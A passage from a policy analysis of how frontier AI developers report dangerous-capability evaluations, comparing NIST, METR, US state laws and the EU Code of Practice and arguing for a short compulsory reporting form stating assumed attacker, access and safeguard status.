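NIST, the US standards agency, takes a broader approach in AI 800-1, its draft guidance on misuse risk. The draft recommends that developers identify who might misuse a model and how, test with those people in mind, consider model theft, and be open about their methods. These recommendations cover all three assumptions in substance, but treat them more as steps in managing risk than as labels for each published score.

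METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the Code with SB 53 and marks which passages come from the Code, SB 53 or neither. Its commitments on access and safeguards, including outside testing of versions with minimal safeguards, largely follow the Code. Its treatment of attackers is uneven. It proposes security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights of a model with dangerous cyber abilities, but it defines those abilities by whether the model alone can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a human expert eight hours.

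One sentence in METR's draft goes further than the state laws by committing the developer to a full new assessment whenever there is a material change in its decision to accept a risk "or its underlying assumptions". The developer could hardly keep that commitment without a record of those assumptions. However, METR says the text doesn't represent what it would recommend independent of regulatory requirements.

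None of these four documents is legally binding on its own. In California and New York, a large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national standards and industry-consensus best practices, but the developer can simply say that it considered STREAM. It would be legally bound to follow STREAM only if it promised to do so in its framework. Under the Code, a standard that developers widely accept could help define best practice in testing, but signatories still wouldn't have to use that standard's report layout.

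### Would a compulsory template help?

A template would make reports easier to compare and the duties easier to enforce. A state that objects to a vague summary now has to argue about what "summary" means. If the template had a line for safeguard status and the developer left it blank, there would be little to argue about. A template could also save developers time. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page one, and when they wrote their own examples, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

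The usual objection to a standard form, that it would be too rigid, is a good reason not to prescribe tests but a much weaker reason not to prescribe labels. Tests go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's plan to drop its DNA-screening test suggests, so a form that required particular tests would soon produce useless numbers. But whatever tests developers use in 2030, readers will still need to know who the assumed attacker was and whether the filters were on.

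A more serious worry is that developers could fill in the form with vague answers, such as "malicious actors" in the attacker field and "standard safeguards" in the next one. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For instance, they ask whether a report gives the question-writers' experience, rather than whether it describes how a test was developed. They also had five people grade two reports using near-final criteria, which they then clarified in response. Regulators could do the same before making a form compulsory.

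Words such as "novice" can mean different things in different reports. The invented developer's novices have no laboratory training, while the novices in STREAM's example may have a science degree. If both appeared under the same heading, the reports would look more comparable than they were. The form should have fields for education, laboratory experience, money and time, and allow "we made no assumption" as an answer.

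A template might also help attackers if it required sensitive details beyond the three assumptions. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold such details from the public if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then confirms what it has seen. A form could include a box for that confirmation.

On balance, a short compulsory form seems worth having. For each test that supports the verdict, it would list the attacker, access, model version, safeguards, elicitation, score and baseline, and leave everything else to the developer. A developer could still choose a convenient attacker, but a line for "attackers considered but not tested" would make that choice visible.

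### Who could impose one?

New York could act first through its new office, whose rulemaking power Morrison Foerster calls broad. A rule could require large developers to attach the form to every transparency report. Since most developers would rather publish one system card than two, readers in California and Illinois would probably get the same form without any change in their own laws. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would probably block such a rule.

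In California, only the legislature could add a mandatory form. The same is true in Illinois, where the agency can decide what information goes into a company's registration statement but has no express power to add items to transparency reports.

The EU has several routes. The Code's recitals require signatories to interpret the Code in line with AI Office guidance, so the office could publish a form for Model Reports and say that it regards a completed form as good evidence of compliance. The transparency chapter already includes a Model Documentation Form, which AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says developers can fill in to meet their general documentation duties, but the safety chapter has no equivalent. The chairs wanted the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the field developed, and suggested reviewing the safety chapter about every two years.

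Guidance under the Code wouldn't bind Meta, which hasn't signed it. The Commission can send Meta formal requests for information or, more permanently, use Article 53(6) of the AI Act to amend the list of technical documentation in Annex XI as technology develops. If it added the assumed attacker, access conditions and safeguard status to that list, every developer of a model with systemic risk would have to document them, whether or not it had signed the Code. The European Parliament or the Council could veto the change, and developers would have to give the information to regulators on request, but not to the public.
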